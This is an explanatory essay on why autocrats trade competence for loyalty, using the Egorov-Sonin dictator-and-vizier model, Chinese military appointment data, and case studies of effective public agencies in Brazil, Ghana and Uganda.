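# Pockets of effectiveness: competent agencies and secret projects inside autocratic states

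## Why autocrats choose loyalty over competence, and what counts as an exception

A pocket of effectiveness is a public organisation that does its official job relatively well in a state where most do not. Central banks, tax authorities and national oil companies are the usual examples. Some autocracies with otherwise poor public services contain one or two such organisations, and a few have also built rockets and nuclear weapons. Political scientists find this puzzling because one of their best-known theories implies that autocracies should do most things badly, since a ruler who fears betrayal has reason to choose loyal subordinates over able ones. Autocrats who want advanced AI now face the same problem, because they need able people to build it.

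### Enclaves and pockets of effectiveness

Under patrimonial rule, a government hands out posts and money as personal favours in return for loyalty. The head of customs, for example, owes the job to the ruler and keeps it by staying useful to them, whether or not the customs service collects much. A personalist regime is an autocracy in which one person holds power, rather than a party, an army or a royal house. Patrimonial practices occur under many kinds of government, including elected ones, but they are harder to check in a personalist regime because one person can overrule everyone else.

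An enclave is any agency, company or project that a ruler exempts from the rules governing the rest of the state. It may pay more than the civil service, hire by examination, or keep its own revenue. Exemption does not guarantee that an enclave performs well. *The politics of state capacity and development in Africa* (Hickey 2019) lists predation among the reasons elites protect particular agencies, and an enclave protected for that reason may do little except enrich them.

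Hickey adopts Michael Roll's 2014 definition of pockets of effectiveness: "public organisations that are relatively effective in providing public goods and services" that fall within their official mandate, in a setting where effective service is not the norm. The comparison is with the rest of the same state, so a tax authority that would look ordinary in Denmark can qualify. A police force that excels at extorting shopkeepers does not qualify, because extortion is outside its official mandate.

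As Hickey points out, the definition excludes non-governmental organisations and one-off projects. A programme to build a country's first atomic bomb is a one-off project, so even if it is a very successful enclave, it is not a pocket of effectiveness in Roll's sense. Weapons programmes resemble well-run central banks, but lessons from one do not automatically apply to the other, because an agency has to keep working for decades, often under several rulers, while a project only has to hold together until it delivers. The definition also does not require an autocracy. Several of the best-studied agencies are in Ghana, where power changes hands by election, so their survival alone does not show what an autocrat would tolerate.

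Older writing often calls these organisations "islands". Hickey prefers "pockets" because "island" suggests an agency cut off from the politics around it, when those politics determine whether the agency survives.

### The dictator and the vizier

The standard account of why autocrats choose loyalty over competence is *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin. (A vizier was a sultan's chief minister.) They argue that able subordinates are more dangerous to a ruler, so insecure rulers choose less able ones. In *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, the political scientist Scott Gehlbach credits their paper with the first model of this loyalty-competence trade-off in autocracies.

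The model has three characters, namely a dictator, a vizier and an enemy who wants the dictator's place. The enemy may be strong or weak, and the dictator cannot tell which. In the more general form that Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, give to the same idea, events run in this order:

1. The dictator appoints a vizier and chooses how competent the vizier will be. Competence here means accuracy in judging whether the dictator is in real danger.
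2. The vizier receives a sign that the enemy is strong or that the enemy is weak. The more competent the vizier, the more often the sign is right.
3. The vizier learns what the enemy would pay for treason, in money or in office under the next regime. The dictator does not know the size of this bribe.
4. The vizier reports the sign truthfully, or lies and tells the dictator that all is well.
5. The dictator acts on the report. A warning leads to precautions, which are costly but always work. The dictator falls only if the enemy is strong and nobody took precautions.
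6. The winner settles accounts. A surviving dictator pays a loyal vizier and punishes a treacherous one; a victorious enemy pays the bribe.

The 2011 version assumed that the vizier was fully informed whenever the dictator was safe. The later version allows for mistakes in both directions, which simplifies the algebra without changing the logic.

A vizier who thinks the enemy is weak has no reason to lie, because he expects the dictator to survive and find out. He is tempted only when the signs point to a strong enemy. An honest warning would then save the dictator and earn the vizier a guaranteed reward. If he commits treason instead, he gets the bribe if the signs were right but is punished if they were wrong. An able vizier rarely misreads the signs, so he risks little by betraying the dictator. Threats do little to deter him, because the dictator can punish him only after surviving the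 plot, and he betrays only when survival is unlikely.

Egorov and Sonin turn this into a price. Let *q* be the probability that the enemy is strong, *θ* the vizier's accuracy (from ½, a coin toss, to 1, certainty), *w* the reward for loyalty and *π* the punishment for failed treason. A vizier who has seen signs of a strong enemy stays loyal as long as the bribe does not exceed

R* = w + [(1 − q)(1 − θ) / (qθ)] × (w + π).

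The fraction in square brackets gives the odds that the alarm is false. As the vizier's accuracy rises, the fraction shrinks towards zero and so does the expected punishment, leaving only the reward for loyalty to protect the dictator. A more competent vizier will therefore betray the dictator for less. Higher pay raises the price of treason for every vizier, harsher punishment raises it for viziers who are in doubt, and a shakier regime (a higher *q*) lowers it.

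In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, a column for The Moscow Times, Sonin argues that competent people tend to see a leader's weakness and change sides sooner. Leaders therefore favour loyalty over competence more strongly when their hold on power is weaker and they have more to fear from losing it. His historical example is Hitler, who in the last months of the war replaced professional commanders with old colleagues from the founding of the Nazi Party. Sonin calls his account a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how appointments work but is poor for forecasting.

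The model's narrow definition of "competence" matters a great deal for exceptions. It covers only the ability to tell whether the ruler is about to fall, and a brilliant metallurgist may have no idea who is plotting in the palace. To conclude from the model that autocracies have bad engineers, one must also assume that people who are good at their work are good at judging political danger, or that a rival would pay well for them. This is easy to believe of generals, interior ministers and police chiefs, but much less obvious for metallurgists.

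### A worked example

Suppose that the enemy is strong with probability 0.3, that loyalty pays 1, and that failed treason costs 2. (These figures, and the table that follows, are this text's own illustration; Egorov and Sonin did not publish them.)

A vizier who knows only that the enemy has a 0.3 chance of being strong will betray the ruler only for a bribe above 8. With a bribe of 8, treason has a 0.3 chance of gaining him 8 and a 0.7 chance of losing him 2, so its expected payoff is 0.3 × 8 − 0.7 × 2 = 1, the same as the payoff from loyalty. A vizier who knows that the enemy is strong faces no risk and will betray the ruler for any bribe above 1.

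If the dictator doubles the punishment from 2 to 4, the uninformed vizier's price rises from 8 to about 12.7, but the informed vizier's stays at 1. Doubling the reward for loyalty instead raises the informed vizier's price to 2. A ruler who wants to keep a well-informed subordinate therefore has to reward him, because harsher punishment deters only the uninformed. If the regime weakens, so that the enemy is strong with probability 0.6, even the uninformed vizier's price drops to 3 under the original punishment.

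A dictator should still avoid hiring a fool, who would miss real dangers. To see how to balance loyalty against competence, suppose that the bribes on offer follow an exponential distribution with an average of 2, so small bribes are common and large ones are rare. The dictator can then fall in two ways.

| How often the vizier reads the enemy correctly | Bribe at which the vizier turns | Dictator falls because the vizier missed the danger | Dictator falls because the vizier sold out | Total risk |
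|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.0 | 15.0% | 0.3% | 15.3% |
| 75% | 3.3 | 7.5% | 4.2% | 11.7% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 3.0% | 11.1% | 14.1% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0% | 18.2% | 18.2% |

With these numbers, the perfectly informed vizier is the most dangerous of the four, even more than one who tosses a coin. The safest is right about three times in four, but he also raises a false alarm about 14 per cent of the time, which leads the dictator to take unnecessary precautions. A dictator who finds precautions very burdensome will accept more danger and appoint a more competent vizier.

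### What makes a ruler insecure

Egorov and Sonin prove more generally that a dictator picks a more competent vizier when precautions are more burdensome, and a less competent one when the stakes are higher. The stakes are the gap between how the dictator fares after winning a power struggle and after losing one. A dictator who expects quiet exile after defeat can therefore risk a more competent vizier than one who expects execution.

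The first version of *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2023), since revised for the *American Journal of Political Science*, uses a theory of repression to explain why losing power is so dangerous for autocrats. Whoever wins a power struggle decides whether to kill the loser. A loser left alive usually returns as the next challenger, while killing the loser may leave the winner with no challenger for a while. But killing also gives the winner a permanent reputation as a killer. If that ruler later falls, the successor has good reason to kill the ruler too, fearing what a known killer would do on returning to power. Repression therefore makes a challenge less likely but defeat more likely to be fatal. The frightened ruler then appoints less competent people, whose worse advice makes a fatal mistake more likely.

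The proofs show that a ruler with a record of repression always executes a rival who has none, because the ruler has no reputation left to protect. A winner without such a record executes a loser who has one, provided that the winner's own chance of dying naturally is small enough. When these two types compete, both appoint viziers of the same low quality because each expects to be killed after losing. A ruthless rival is therefore enough to make a ruler with no record of repression choose a mediocre vizier.

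For the case in their title, Egorov and Sonin point out that Vladimir Putin relied more and more on old personal connections over his quarter-century in power, gave high government posts to as many as seven former bodyguards, and before February 2022 ignored military and foreign-policy experts who did not fully support an invasion. In 2023 they wrote that the war would very likely bring down the regime, but in the 2026 revision they write only of the damage it has done. They chose their other examples, including Saddam Hussein in Kuwait and the Argentine junta in the Falklands, because they ended in disaster, so these cases cannot show how often frightened rulers blunder. They also cite broader evidence, including work by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, who used leaders' unexpected deaths to isolate the effect of individual rulers and found the most harm under unconstrained autocrats.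 But that evidence concerns economic growth and includes little about who was advising whom.

Egorov and Sonin also name an exception: Francisco Franco, who brought in technocrats in 1957–59, late in a long dictatorship. The reforms prepared the way for Spain's economic boom. Egorov and Sonin explain that repression had already fallen drastically by then, which in their model lowers the stakes and lets a dictator risk appointing able ministers. The order of events fits this explanation, but this is only one case, and the same order would fit the view that a regime short of money needed economists.

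Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, argues that able subordinates have less reason to work for a dictator's survival because they would find a place under the next ruler. Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja are working on a model in which the vizier tries to become dictator rather than selling out to an enemy. They argue in their abstract for the American Economic Association's *Models of Autocracy* (2026) session that competent agents have a better chance of seizing power, and also more to gain from it because they would be better able to prevent the next coup.

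They identify three kinds of regime, which Gehlbach names after historical figures. Under the "Idi Amin Principle", the ruler governs without a regular right-hand man, as Amin did in Uganda, often serving as his own defence minister. Such rulers are too incompetent to be sure of winning a contest with a deputy, or the spoils of office are so large that any deputy would be tempted to challenge them. Under the "Molotov Principle", which they regard as the general case, the ruler takes a deputy who is neither too able nor too incompetent, much like the three-in-four vizier above. The "Atatürk Principle" covers very competent rulers, who can risk appointing very competent deputies, as Kemal Atatürk did with İsmet İnönü. Gehlbach calls such partnerships the exception, and they also require luck, since the right deputy has to be available. The model is unfinished, but unlike Egorov and Sonin's,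 it offers a reason why two equally autocratic rulers might tolerate very different amounts of talent.

### Evidence from the Chinese army

Armies are a good place to test whether rulers put loyalty before competence, because a ruler needs officers who can win a war and will not stage a coup, and the records of their careers survive. In *How the Party Commands the Gun*, Mattingly (2022) collected more than 10,000 appointments of over 1,200 officers in China's People's Liberation Army. He used a past career tie to a top party leader as the measure of loyalty, and combat experience as one measure of professional skill. He compared periods of domestic threat (the elite splits and protests of 1987 and 1989, and the fall of the politician Bo Xilai in 2012) with periods of foreign threat, chiefly the tension with the United States over Taiwan that began in the late 1990s.

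Around the domestic crises, the share of generals on the party's Central Committee with ties to a top leader rose from 21 to 39 per cent. Under foreign threat, the share with combat experience rose from 6 to 23 per cent. In ordinary times, leaders looked for both qualities. This last result qualifies the theory, because it means that rulers do not always give up competence for loyalty. They give more weight to loyalty when they fear domestic rivals and to competence when they fear a foreign enemy.

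The study appeared in a journal in 2024, and Jetter and Swasito (2024) re-ran it in *A Comment on "How the Party Commands the Gun"*. They reproduced all the main results from Mattingly's own data. When they replaced his choice of crisis years with other, data-driven measures of domestic threat, the estimates changed substantially, in some cases reversing sign. The estimates for foreign threat kept their direction more consistently, but their size still varied. Mattingly (2024), in *Response to Jetter and Swasito (2024)*, welcomed the exercise and noted that the disagreement arises with the alternative data sources. Because there are so few crises to compare, the results depend a good deal on which years count as crises. The evidence is therefore weaker for the finding closest to Egorov and Sonin, that a ruler afraid of rivals at home promotes friends, than for the exception, that a ruler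 afraid of a foreign army promotes people who can fight.

In *Networks of coercion*, Jost and Mattingly (2025) assembled a larger dataset of over 117,000 postings of 34,140 Chinese officers and mapped the ties between the entire civilian and military elite from 1927 to 2014. Civilian politicians with strong ties to the military were more likely to reach the Central Committee but less likely to reach the Politburo Standing Committee, the small body at the very top. The penalty fell mainly on those outside the leader's own circle. Jost and Mattingly read this as a strategy of buying off dangerous people with honours while keeping them out of positions from which they could challenge the leader. They did not measure talent, and the danger they describe comes from military ties, which competent and incompetent politicians can both have.

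Recent purges in China show how hard it is to judge such motives from outside. According to War on the Rocks, an official American report lists 43 Chinese generals and admirals purged after July 2023, 29 of them senior operational commanders. A ruler who feared able officers would do this, but so might one cleaning up corruption. Mattingly's theory does not resolve this ambiguity, because it makes no prediction for a leader who faces serious threats both at home and abroad.

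### Loyal experts

Many autocrats appoint experts, and many of those experts stay loyal. If loyalty and competence are this easy to combine, the trade-off between them may not describe real governments well.

Morocco offers good evidence for the objection. York (2024), in *Ministries matter*, used data on more than 27,000 requests from legislators to ministries there to study how non-partisan technocrats behave when a regime puts them in charge. They cooperated less with parliament than other ministers did, probably, York argues, because they depended on the regime for their jobs and were loyal to it. *Ministries matter* also reports that such appointees are, if anything, more common in autocracies than in democracies. A technocrat with no party, region or following can offer a rival only expertise. This clarifies the model more than it refutes it, since the bribe is small because the expert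 is worth little to a conspiracy. York measured only how ministries dealt with the legislature, though, so the study does not show that the technocrats ran them well.

Argentina's last military dictatorship shows another way around the problem. The army needed capable officers in command posts, but these were also the officers most able to rebel. The Hertie School's *Christian Gläßel explores trade-offs in officer command assignments* discusses a chapter by Gläßel and co-authors, which describes how a regime can give the most desirable commands to the capable officers likeliest to be disgruntled, to keep them loyal. This is equivalent to raising the reward for loyalty in the worked example, the one measure that still works on the well informed. The same regime's secret police, however, drew the least capable officers. Mattingly, citing earlier research by Adam Scharpf and Gläßel, reports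 that they joined partly because they had few prospects elsewhere, which also kept them loyal.

Rulers can also protect themselves in other ways. In a model by R. Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev, which Egorov and Sonin discuss, the ruler appoints the most competent general available and keeps the general in check by underfunding the army. Regimes that came out of a revolution often place political commissars throughout the ranks, and these regimes have few coups even though their armies are strong. Both methods have drawbacks, since an underfunded general wins fewer battles and a commissar takes up time and can overrule people who know better.

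I think the objection succeeds against the crude version of the theory, in which autocrats want fools, but not against the version in which the drawbacks of competence depend on the post, the person and the ruler's fears. Sonin allows for this variation in his own column, writing that cabinet ministers in Russia cannot be as incompetent as members of parliament because they have more responsibility.

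### When a ruler can afford competence

Put in these terms, the model gives two conditions under which an able subordinate is a good bargain even for a nervous autocrat.

The able person may be unable to profit from treason, which in the algebra means that the bribe never reaches R*. Rivals may have no use for a specialist in neutron physics. The specialist may work in a closed town and hear nothing about the ruler's troubles, so that even a brilliant scientist's accuracy, in the model's sense, is close to chance. Or the present ruler may reward the specialist so well, in money or prestige, that no successor could be expected to match it. *Loyalty and Competence*, a statistical test of several theories of this kind on public agencies, fits the pattern fairly well: officials were highly competent where they had few contacts in the private sector, few chances to take bribes and the prospect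 of a long career. Its remaining finding fits less well, because officials were also more competent in powerful agencies, where loyalty mattered most and the simple trade-off predicts loyal mediocrities. The theories it tests apply to elected governments as much as to kings, so the result may be more informative about agencies in general than about those of a dictator who fears betrayal.

The other condition is that failure threatens the ruler more than betrayal does. If a foreign army may invade next year, a loyal general who loses is no use. Rulers seem to understand this, since a larger share of Chinese generals had combat experience when the country faced a foreign threat. But rulers are seldom in that position. According to figures that Mattingly takes from Barbara Geddes and colleagues, coups accounted for 35 per cent of the breakdowns of autocratic regimes from 1946 to 2010, popular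 revolts for another 25 per cent, and foreign imposition for less than 5 per cent. Losing a war does raise an autocrat's risk of losing office, even without an invasion. Still, given this record, a ruler would worry about the palace guard first, and would want a pressing reason before trusting an important task to people chosen for ability.

The scientists in a secret weapons programme can meet both conditions, but the person who supervises them may not. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the Soviet atomic project, had also run the secret police, and was probably as well placed as any subordinate to profit from treason. Central bankers and tax collectors fall between these two cases. They command no troops, but they handle money that every faction wants, and the ruler may not feel the effects of their failures for years.

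## Public agencies in Brazil, Ghana, Uganda and Rwanda

Researchers have found several economic agencies that did good work for a decade or longer in states otherwise run through patronage. They studied Brazil first and African countries later. Few of their cases come from an outright dictatorship. Ghana and Zambia hold competitive elections, and Brazil changed regime more than once during the period studied. Uganda and Rwanda also hold elections, but the same ruler keeps winning them.

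### Brazil under Vargas and after

Getúlio Vargas ruled Brazil as a dictator from 1937 to 1945. His government created a series of semi-autonomous agencies, tied them directly to the presidency and kept their funding out of the regular budget process, according to Merilee Grindle's *Jobs for the Boys* (2012), a history of patronage in ten countries on which Hickey draws heavily. Vargas put technical experts in charge and encouraged them to fill the middle and upper ranks with other experts. The agencies, which handled areas such as electric power and statistics, built strong reputations, and Brazilians later called them "pockets of efficiency".

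Vargas's government also tried to bring merit-based hiring to the whole civil service through its Administrative Department of Public Service, but the reform met too much resistance and failed. Some of the department's frustrated staff then left for agencies that would become pockets of effectiveness, including the national development bank.

Barbara Geddes gave the classic explanation in *Building "State" Autonomy in Brazil, 1930–1964* (1990) and in a later book, *Politician's Dilemma*. Politicians survive by giving jobs to supporters, and a competent civil service would take away their control over those jobs. But a president also needs roads, power stations and growth. Protecting a few important agencies while leaving the rest to supporters lets a president partly meet both needs. Geddes argued that the agencies' fortunes depended on the interests of rulers and parties, at a time when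 many scholars thought that states served the dominant economic class.

Her president worries mainly about losing supporters who expect jobs, unlike the dictator in Egorov and Sonin's model. Elected leaders have this problem as much as autocrats do, and much of the Brazilian record comes from a democracy. The development bank dates from 1952, after Vargas had returned to office by election. Juscelino Kubitschek, the elected president from 1956 to 1961, relied on it for his programme of industrial and infrastructure targets. The bank's history fits poorly with Hickey's summary of several historians, in which the agencies found protection under Vargas's authoritarian regime and suffered once multi-party politics returned.

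Geddes and Grindle also disagree about what protected the agencies. Geddes argues that a pocket exists to the extent that it escapes patronage. Grindle replies that presidential patronage created these agencies, and that their heads also used it to pick recruits who combined expertise with political loyalty. In her account, patronage is a way of recruiting people. A ruler can use it to hire economists as easily as relatives, but its weakness is that it depends on the whim of whoever controls it.

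Later work on Brazil divides "insulation" into independence from politicians and discretion, meaning freedom from detailed rules. *Two Faces of Autonomy*, a summary from the Stanford research centre CDDRL, reports that the researchers expected more independence to improve an agency's work steadily. They expected discretion to help only up to a point, because both too many rules and too few would do harm. They also allowed for an exception, close to Grindle's view, in which a weak agency might do better with less independence if the politicians who control it appoint well-qualified experts.

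### How small groups work in Ghana

The sociologist Erin Metz McDonnell, quoted by Hickey and Pruce, found that the best- and worst-rated agencies in Ghana differ in their corruption scores about as much as Belgium and Mozambique do. For *Organizational Basis of Government*, Williams interviewed senior managers from 40 of Ghana's central government organisations and found a similarly wide range in the quality of management. All of these organisations operate under the same president, laws and political parties, so national politics alone cannot explain the differences.

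McDonnell wanted to know what the best agencies had in common. She spent almost two years on fieldwork in Ghana, according to the University of Notre Dame's *On the ground in Ghana*. She asked well-informed people which agencies performed best, a method Hickey's team later adopted, and compared those agencies with ordinary organisations in the same state. The Kellogg Institute lists her shorter historical comparisons: the nineteenth-century United States, early twentieth-century China, mid-twentieth-century Kenya and early twenty-first-century Nigeria.

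She calls what she found "interstitial bureaucracy". In an abstract reproduced in Ken Opalo's blog post *Patchwork Leviathans*, she defines interstices as "distinct-yet-embedded subsystems" whose practices clash with those of the dominant institution. A subsystem can be much smaller than a ministry, such as a single division that works to strict professional standards while the rest of the ministry runs on favours.

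Trained and conscientious officials are scarce in a poor state, and McDonnell's central argument in *Patchwork Leviathan* (2020) is that their distribution matters as much as their number. A state might have 25 officials, five in each of five offices, with every file crossing all five desks in an office. If only five of the officials do careful work and each office has one of them, no file is handled carefully from start to finish. If the same five work together in one office, every file sent there is.

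The first task is to recruit people whose working habits are unusual for the place. The second is what McDonnell calls cultivation, in which officials who work among others like themselves come to treat careful, public-spirited work as normal. The group must then defend these habits, because it still depends on the rest of the state for money and cooperation.

McDonnell argues that successful agencies in developing countries reverse some features of Max Weber's classic model of bureaucracy. Weber described a hierarchy of trained officials, run on impersonal rules, that works in much the same way whoever holds a given post. In an established civil service, an official can follow the rules out of habit because everyone else does. But in her conference paper, *Patchwork Leviathan* (2016), McDonnell writes that insiders in an interstice experience the bureaucratic ethos as a project "requiring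 heroic commitment". An agency built this way probably depends more on particular people than Weber's would, and stands to lose more when they leave.

Grindle and Michael Roll, whose definition of pockets of effectiveness Hickey uses, both found that morale is higher where staff feel they belong to an elite separate from the ordinary civil service. Colonial governments in Africa set an uncomfortable precedent for this separation. They reserved trained officials and written procedures for the top of the administration, where expatriate staff expected houses and special allowances, and ruled the countryside through local strongmen. Hickey sees a striking resemblance between this system and modern agencies with separate pay scales and hiring.

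### Comparing countries by their distribution of power

McDonnell explains how a good agency works from the inside. Hickey's project examines why rulers allow one to exist, and looks for the reason in each country's political settlement, the distribution of power among elites that underlies its institutions. The theory comes mainly from the economist Mushtaq Khan. A ruling coalition with only weak rivals can plan for the long term, so it may build institutions that take years to produce benefits. A coalition that may lose power soon will use public money and jobs to keep its supporters.

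Hickey's team first chose two countries where power was relatively concentrated, Rwanda and Uganda, and two where it was more dispersed, Ghana and Zambia. They later added Kenya. In each of the first four, they aimed to interview 20 to 30 people who knew the state well, including officials, politicians, aid workers, business people and journalists, and asked which agencies stood out as highly effective. They then checked the answers against performance data, such as inflation figures for central banks, because good publicity may give an agency a better reputation than it deserves.

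Experts in all four countries mostly named finance ministries (usually the budget department), central banks and revenue authorities. Rulers need all three to keep the state running, and foreign lenders watch them closely and pay for training. Their work also suits small groups of specialists. A few dozen economists can set interest rates, while better schooling depends on what thousands of teachers do every day. Some exceptions, such as Uganda's water corporation and a Zambian institute that certifies seeds, had no obvious political explanation.

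The team also asked how many of the country's agencies regularly did their jobs.

| Country | Distribution of power | What the experts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | Concentrated | A clear majority said that most agencies deliver |
| Uganda | Concentrated | About three-quarters said that only a few deliver, and nobody said most |
| Ghana | Dispersed | Half said most, and half said about half or only a few |
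| Zambia | Dispersed | Almost the same as Uganda |

These answers fit poorly with a simple version of the theory. Power is concentrated in both Uganda and Rwanda, but Uganda resembles Zambia more than it does Rwanda. Rwanda has few pockets of effectiveness because the government seems to have tried to improve the whole state, so the team studied its civil service as a whole and an infrastructure ministry that was improving from a low base. Experts may be reluctant to criticise a government as controlling as Rwanda's, but it also scores better than the governments of Uganda and Zambia in figures from the Mo Ibrahim Foundation, which rates African governance.

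Concentrated power evidently does not determine how a ruler uses it. Hickey borrows a further condition from political scientist Dan Slater, who argues that elites build strong states when they fear overthrow from below. Hickey and Pruce conclude from the finished project that rulers extend their investment from a few agencies to the whole state only when they see certain social groups as a serious threat. The requirements for a single agency are lower. It needs a ruler who forms a coalition with technocrats and a head with enough political skill to use the room to act that this creates.

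### The rise and decline of the Bank of Uganda

Uganda's central bank became a pocket of effectiveness, lost its independence and partly regained it, all under one president. *The politics of central banking in Uganda* (Hickey and Matsiko, 2023) traces the bank's record up to early 2019, using official statistics and about 40 interviews with bank staff and people who worked closely with them.

For 25 years after it was founded in 1966, the Bank of Uganda was an enclave that did its job badly. Its staff were always paid well and on time, but governments used it as a source of cash. Idi Amin allegedly had its governor murdered in 1972 for refusing to print money, and from 1973 the government regularly broke the legal limit on borrowing from the Bank. Yoweri Museveni, who led a rebel army to power in 1986, also spent freely at first. Inflation averaged 191 per cent a year from 1986 to 1989.

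A fiscal crisis in early 1992 changed President Museveni's mind. Emmanuel Tumusiime-Mutebile, a senior government economist and former Marxist, told him that overspending was a form of indiscipline, like indiscipline in an army. Museveni fully backed the economists. The finance ministry began releasing money each month according to what the state had collected, and a Bank of Uganda official recalled that prices stopped rising within three months. Reforms in 1993 gave the Bank autonomy, and the 1995 constitution placed it beyond the control of "any person or authority". Inflation averaged 4.9 per cent from 1995 to 2005, compared with an African average of 6.5 per cent.

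Good working habits supported the legal change. Officials from the Bank and the finance ministry sat on a joint committee and met informally on Fridays. The Bank's research staff insisted that monetary policy decisions be based on evidence. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank provided money and advice. Mutebile, governor from 2001 until his death in 2022, was known for saying no, even to the president.

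The arrangement weakened after the mid-2000s. Oil discoveries and Chinese investment reduced the influence of Western donors, and a strong opposition challenge in the 2006 election shook Museveni. Before the 2011 election his government spent large amounts of cash in rural areas. Mutebile later admitted that the Bank had sold so many Treasury bills for the government that he could not tell how much of the money had gone into the campaign. The government also took about $700 million from the country's reserves to buy six Russian fighter jets, which left the Bank less able to support the currency. Inflation averaged nearly 19 per cent in 2011 and peaked at 30.5 per cent. Food prices, a falling currency and rapid growth in lending all contributed, but a study for the European Union found that economic causes could not explain the whole rise.

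Street protests in the capital then gave Museveni a reason to want low inflation again. With his support the Bank raised its interest rate to 23 per cent, and inflation returned to single figures by the end of 2012, although economic growth slowed. A 2015 law limited government borrowing from the Bank to 10 per cent of revenue, down from 18 per cent, though Bank officials had wanted zero. As the 2016 election approached, Mutebile gave interviews at home and abroad about the Bank's independence, and his staff warned the cabinet that another burst of inflation could cause worse unrest. They also raised interest rates early. Inflation stayed low, but the government found campaign money elsewhere by freezing investment and redirecting the budget.

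Meanwhile the Bank was getting worse at its other main job, supervising commercial banks. Its officials closed three of them between 2012 and 2016, and a parliamentary committee later found that the officials had broken the law each time. The serving prime minister was one of the first bank's founders, and Museveni had asked Mutebile to investigate claims that the prime minister was using it to fund a challenge for the presidency. The third, Crane Bank, was the largest Ugandan-owned bank. Supervisors gave one competitor access to its assets before the auditors had reported. Depositors lost nothing and the rest of the banking system stayed sound, but taxpayers bore heavy costs.

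Mutebile was seriously ill for part of this time, and he and his deputy led rival camps within the Bank. Museveni had reappointed him in 2015 despite his health and his public criticism of the president's interference. Hickey and Matsiko report that Museveni had recently dismissed a prime minister from Mutebile's region and felt unable to offend its politicians again. A ruler can evidently keep a competent critic for reasons that have little to do with competence or loyalty. Museveni's frequent choice of women to run important agencies fits the loyalty-competence trade-off better. Hickey suggests he may think them less likely to turn the post into a rival power base.

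Other Ugandan agencies rose and fell at different times. Political pressure reached the finance ministry several years before it reached the Bank, and Hickey and Matsiko think the Bank's stronger legal autonomy delayed it. According to most observers in Hickey's *The politics of taxation in Uganda*, the tax authority performed best from 1991 to 1997 and again from 2005 to 2012. The second period began just as the finance ministry was declining, so a weakening ruler may still protect one agency while putting pressure on another.

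### Leaders inside and patrons above

Researchers have long disagreed about whether an agency's success depends more on its managers or its political patrons. In 2008 David Leonard sorted the explanations into five broad hypotheses, which Roll reduced to politics, leadership and the nature of the task. Leonard's boldest hypothesis is that an organisation's political surroundings "ultimately will overcome and dominate all other causal factors". Roll adds that protection is most likely under a strong leader who faces little risk, especially early or midway through a term, and in policy areas that matter to elites.

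Patrons have had mixed motives. In Nigeria, the vice-president's wife took a personal interest in human trafficking, which led to the creation of an agency to fight it. In Uganda, where the president and many ministers own cattle, the dairy industry has received more attention than fisheries. A personal stake can also harm an agency, because its patrons want particular results.

The argument that managers matter comes partly from Grindle's earlier research. In a 1997 study of public organisations in developing countries, she found that a sense of mission improved performance more than rules or pay did. Leonard had also stressed the professionalism of managers in 1991. These findings are hard to interpret because success can also produce a sense of mission. Staff who receive good equipment and few calls from politicians have more reason to believe in their work.

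The Bank of Uganda offers a rough test of Leonard's hypothesis, because Mutebile was governor during the good years, the capture of 2011 and the recovery. The biggest change in 2011 was the president's need for campaign money, which supports the hypothesis. But from 2012 to 2016, under the same president, one department of the Bank recovered while another decayed. Political interference may explain some of the decay, but the feud at the top and the governor's illness were management problems. An agency's performance seems to depend on its managers, within limits set by politics.

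The most useful managers combine expert knowledge with the political skill to persuade a president and judge when to seek publicity. Researchers call them "technopols". In *Pockets of effectiveness, political settlements and technopols in Uganda*, Hickey, Bukenya and Matsiko attribute the success of agencies there to technopols' long tenure, presidential protection and foreign support. Lindsay Whitfield and Ole Therkildsen likewise concluded that hiring on merit works best when the people hired are also loyal.

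### Does autocracy help?

Several researchers have noticed that pockets of effectiveness do well under dominant rulers. Mozambique's sugar institute benefited from the long rule of one party, Frelimo, because officials and politicians moved between the same jobs and understood one another. Ghana's national oil company performed unevenly as governments changed. Historical studies also find that patronage lasts longer in countries that hold elections before they build a capable bureaucracy.

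In 2015 the economist Thandika Mkandawire, a leading critic of this literature, objected to the lesson some people draw from it, that new democracies should give "enclaves of rationality" more autonomy. He wrote that such calls treat the rational bureaucracy as the ideal and politics as its enemy, a view he traced to an anti-democratic strain in Weber's thought. An agency that voters cannot influence may efficiently pursue goals they do not want.

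His second complaint was about method. Many scholars explain African politics by "neopatrimonialism", a mixture of personal rule and formal bureaucracy that supposedly ruins economic performance. When a country with such a government does well, they credit an enclave that has somehow escaped the system, so no evidence can count against the theory. Hickey accepts much of this criticism and tries to avoid the problem by treating the agencies as products of ordinary politics. That works only if his approach can predict which rulers will protect which agencies, and so far it does so loosely.

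Hickey replies that most of the studies are about how united the elite is rather than regime type, and that elections matter less than whether the people who share power agree to leave an agency alone. Ghana's Cocoa Board has kept its protection through changes of governing party because cocoa earns much of the country's foreign exchange, which every government needs. Dominant rulers in Angola and Zaire, however, used their power to plunder. Elite unity is also harder to observe than an election, and a researcher who already knows that an agency survived may infer from this that elites agreed to leave it alone.

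Researchers also disagree about whether threats to rulers help or hinder effective institutions. Whitfield and her co-authors find that secure rulers create pockets more easily, because they can withstand the anger of those who lose jobs and contracts. Slater argues that threatened elites build stronger institutions. Both can be right if the source of the threat differs. Rulers have to placate rivals within the ruling coalition with posts, while a discontented population may demand services that only a working state can supply. Mattingly's work on Chinese generals likewise suggests that the source of a threat matters.

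### Whether success spreads

Roll found little evidence that one good agency improves the rest of the state, as aid agencies hope it will, and some evidence that it makes it worse. A protected agency can draw the best-qualified staff away from ordinary ministries and take a guaranteed share of the budget. Few of its employees will take what they have learned to a ministry of health, because they earn much more at the agency and have good prospects abroad. Research on semi-independent agencies in general has found that government performance tended to decline after they were created.

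The British Treasury is the best counterexample. In the eighteenth century it employed about 14,000 of Britain's 17,000 public officials. It introduced examinations for its own staff in the 1830s, and later used its control over funding, pensions and many appointments to extend a career civil service across the government. Few modern central banks have that much control over other departments. In the United States, by contrast, high-performing offices opposed the spread of the civil service system because they wanted to keep control over their own hiring.

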